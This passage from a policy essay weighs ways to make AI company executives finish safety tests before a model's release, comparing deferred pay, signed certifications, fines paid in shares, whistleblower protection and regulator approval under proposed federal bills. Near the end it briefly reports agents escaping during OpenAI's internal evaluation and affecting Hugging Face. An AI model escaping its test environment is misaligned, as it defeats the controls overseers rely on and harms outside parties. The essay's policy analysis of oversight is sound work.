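- **Deferred pay.** The company holds back $20 million of the executive's pay for five years and keeps it if there is an incident.
- **A signed statement.** The executive has to certify to a regulator that the company completed its planned tests. If they lie, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes them, whether or not there is an incident. They would lose their job and face a ban from the industry, which they consider as bad as losing $10 million.

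The table compares the executive's expected loss from skipping the tests under each rule. The last column shows what happens if the executive wrongly believes the tests hardly affect safety.

| Rule | Expected loss if they think the added risk is 2% | Expected loss if they think it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Company fine | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Deferred pay | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| False signed statement | $2 million | $2 million |

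The fine has almost no effect. It would have to exceed $550 billion, more than the company is worth, to outweigh the executive's gain.

Deferred pay alone isn't enough here either, but it would be if the company also stopped paying a bonus for releasing on time. The executive would then gain only $100,000 from the early release and risk losing four times as much. A board could defer pay and end the bonus without any new law.

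Only the signed statement outweighs the gain by itself, because the penalty is for lying rather than for causing an accident. Even an executive who believes the model is safe therefore has a reason to finish the tests. That would have been useful at Macondo, where people misjudged the danger. But if the chance of exposure were below about 11%, the expected penalty would be smaller than the gain from lying.

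The executive could also truthfully state that the company had skipped the tests, and still release the model. In that case, the statement helps only if a reader has the power to stop the release.

### Making a signature count

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires chief executives and finance chiefs of American companies to sign statements certifying their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. But a signature alone doesn't prove what the signatory knew. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under this law, said he hadn't known about the fraud there. He was acquitted in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

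A safety statement could reduce this problem by requiring the executive to describe how they looked for dangers and to list any unresolved warnings from staff. Michael Teal approved Boeing's more powerful MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor. If he had needed to sign a list of its known weaknesses, he would have had a strong reason to ask what they were, and engineers would have had a clear opportunity to report them.

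A company might try to protect its leaders by having someone junior sign. The law should therefore require the signature of whoever has the authority to delay the release. For GPT-4o, that person was Sam Altman, if the plaintiffs suing OpenAI are right.

The certifications required by the July FRONTIER Act would not expose decision-makers at AI companies to penalties, because no executive has to sign them. The lead auditor certifies the results of each annual audit, and a senior person at an independent verification organisation certifies that its report leaves out nothing important. The bill also forbids developers to knowingly make false statements in the safety report that accompanies a new model, but the fine falls on the company.

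### Pay that executives can still lose

Deferred pay addresses the long delay between a decision and a penalty. It should also work better than a clawback, because withholding unpaid money is easier than suing a former employee to recover it. British rules already require banks to hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years.

Founders are harder to influence this way. Someone who owned 1.8% of the company in the example would gain $18 million from the early release, and a forfeit of $20 million would add only $400,000 to their expected losses. But the founder could be made to forfeit shares instead. After allowing for their expected loss from the fine, a forfeit of about $720 million in shares, or 8% of their holding, would offset the gain. The founder would have to keep those shares for several years.

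Executives with a lot of pay at stake may also try to hide an incident or argue that it wasn't serious. It would help if a regulator decided what counts as serious, and if people lost more pay for concealing an incident than for reporting it.

None of this works if someone else covers the loss, as insurers did for Boeing's directors. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that require other businesses to indemnify a developer, but it wouldn't stop the developer from indemnifying its own managers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority goes further by barring financial firms from paying, or insuring against, the fines it imposes on their staff.

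A law could still let companies pay for their managers' legal defence, and bar them only from covering penalties for proven fault, to avoid scaring off careful directors. But most cases settle without any finding of fault, and the ban wouldn't apply to those. Legislators could require managers to pay a small fixed share of every settlement themselves, though this would also make some blameless managers pay.

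### Fines paid in shares

Coffee proposed in 1981 that a company could pay a fine by issuing new shares, and Atkinson has also supported the idea. This would allow much larger fines, such as the $220 billion needed to outweigh Anthropic's gain from an early launch in the earlier example. That is about 20% of the company's value, so it could pay by issuing one new share for every four existing shares.

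Each founder's stake would fall from 1.8% to 1.44%, a loss of about $4 billion. The company would keep its cash, so it would have less reason to lay off staff, and a judge would have less reason to reduce the fine to protect their jobs.

If the government held the shares, it would profit from the success of a company it is supposed to regulate. A fund for victims could hold them instead, without voting rights, and sell them gradually. Paying a penalty in shares would not help if a catastrophe ruined the company, because the shares would be worthless. It would also have little effect on an executive who owns few shares.

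Congress doesn't seem to be considering these financial measures. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, doesn't mention deferred pay, limits on indemnifying executives or fines in shares. Neither does the comparison of the three main federal bills by Hashim and colleagues.

### Protecting people who report

All the penalties depend on detection, and whistleblowers make detection more likely, as the employee who told California about Volkswagen's defeat device did. In the release example, a tester who knew the company had skipped the tests could expose a false statement, but only if they were willing to risk their job.

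California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe. Congress has moved more slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a national bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, also included whistleblower protections. Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's core into the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but the bill's summary lists no section on whistleblowers. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, which is useful but wouldn't stop a company from dismissing an employee it suspects of reporting.

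AI companies can reasonably worry that disclosures will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Protecting reports to a regulator, but not necessarily leaks to the press, would address most of that concern.

### Stopping the release instead

All these measures are meant to make someone fear the consequences of a bad decision. A regulator could instead be given the power to hold back a model, whatever the executive earns, owns or believes. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations (ARI, 2026).

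Each of the three main federal bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' account of the latest versions of the bills.

| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
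| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It includes civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

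The best evidence for this approach comes from pollution control, where regulation that included permits and inspections greatly reduced some contaminated discharges. But the FAA approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding MCAS, and Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests. Evaluators therefore need to see how an AI company builds and uses its models, as well as how the models perform in tests.

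Regulators also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which a government body would have to test every frontier model but could not block any, and developers could release a model if the testers missed a deadline. Under those rules, an understaffed regulator would make little difference. The problem may be manageable, because there are only about five frontier developers, and the Institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. It also considers liability for severe harm a necessary backstop.

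Testing before public release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was evaluating them internally. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use, but that might not cover an accident during the tests. To cover that case, inspectors would have to check the test environment before testing began.

Some form of approval may already exist. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration's actions since April 2026 amount to licensing in practice, although an executive order in June said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Writing this into law could be difficult. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice passed. Companies are also trying to shape the federal rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines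 its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but during those 18 months the developers' executives would still make most decisions about when a model is ready.
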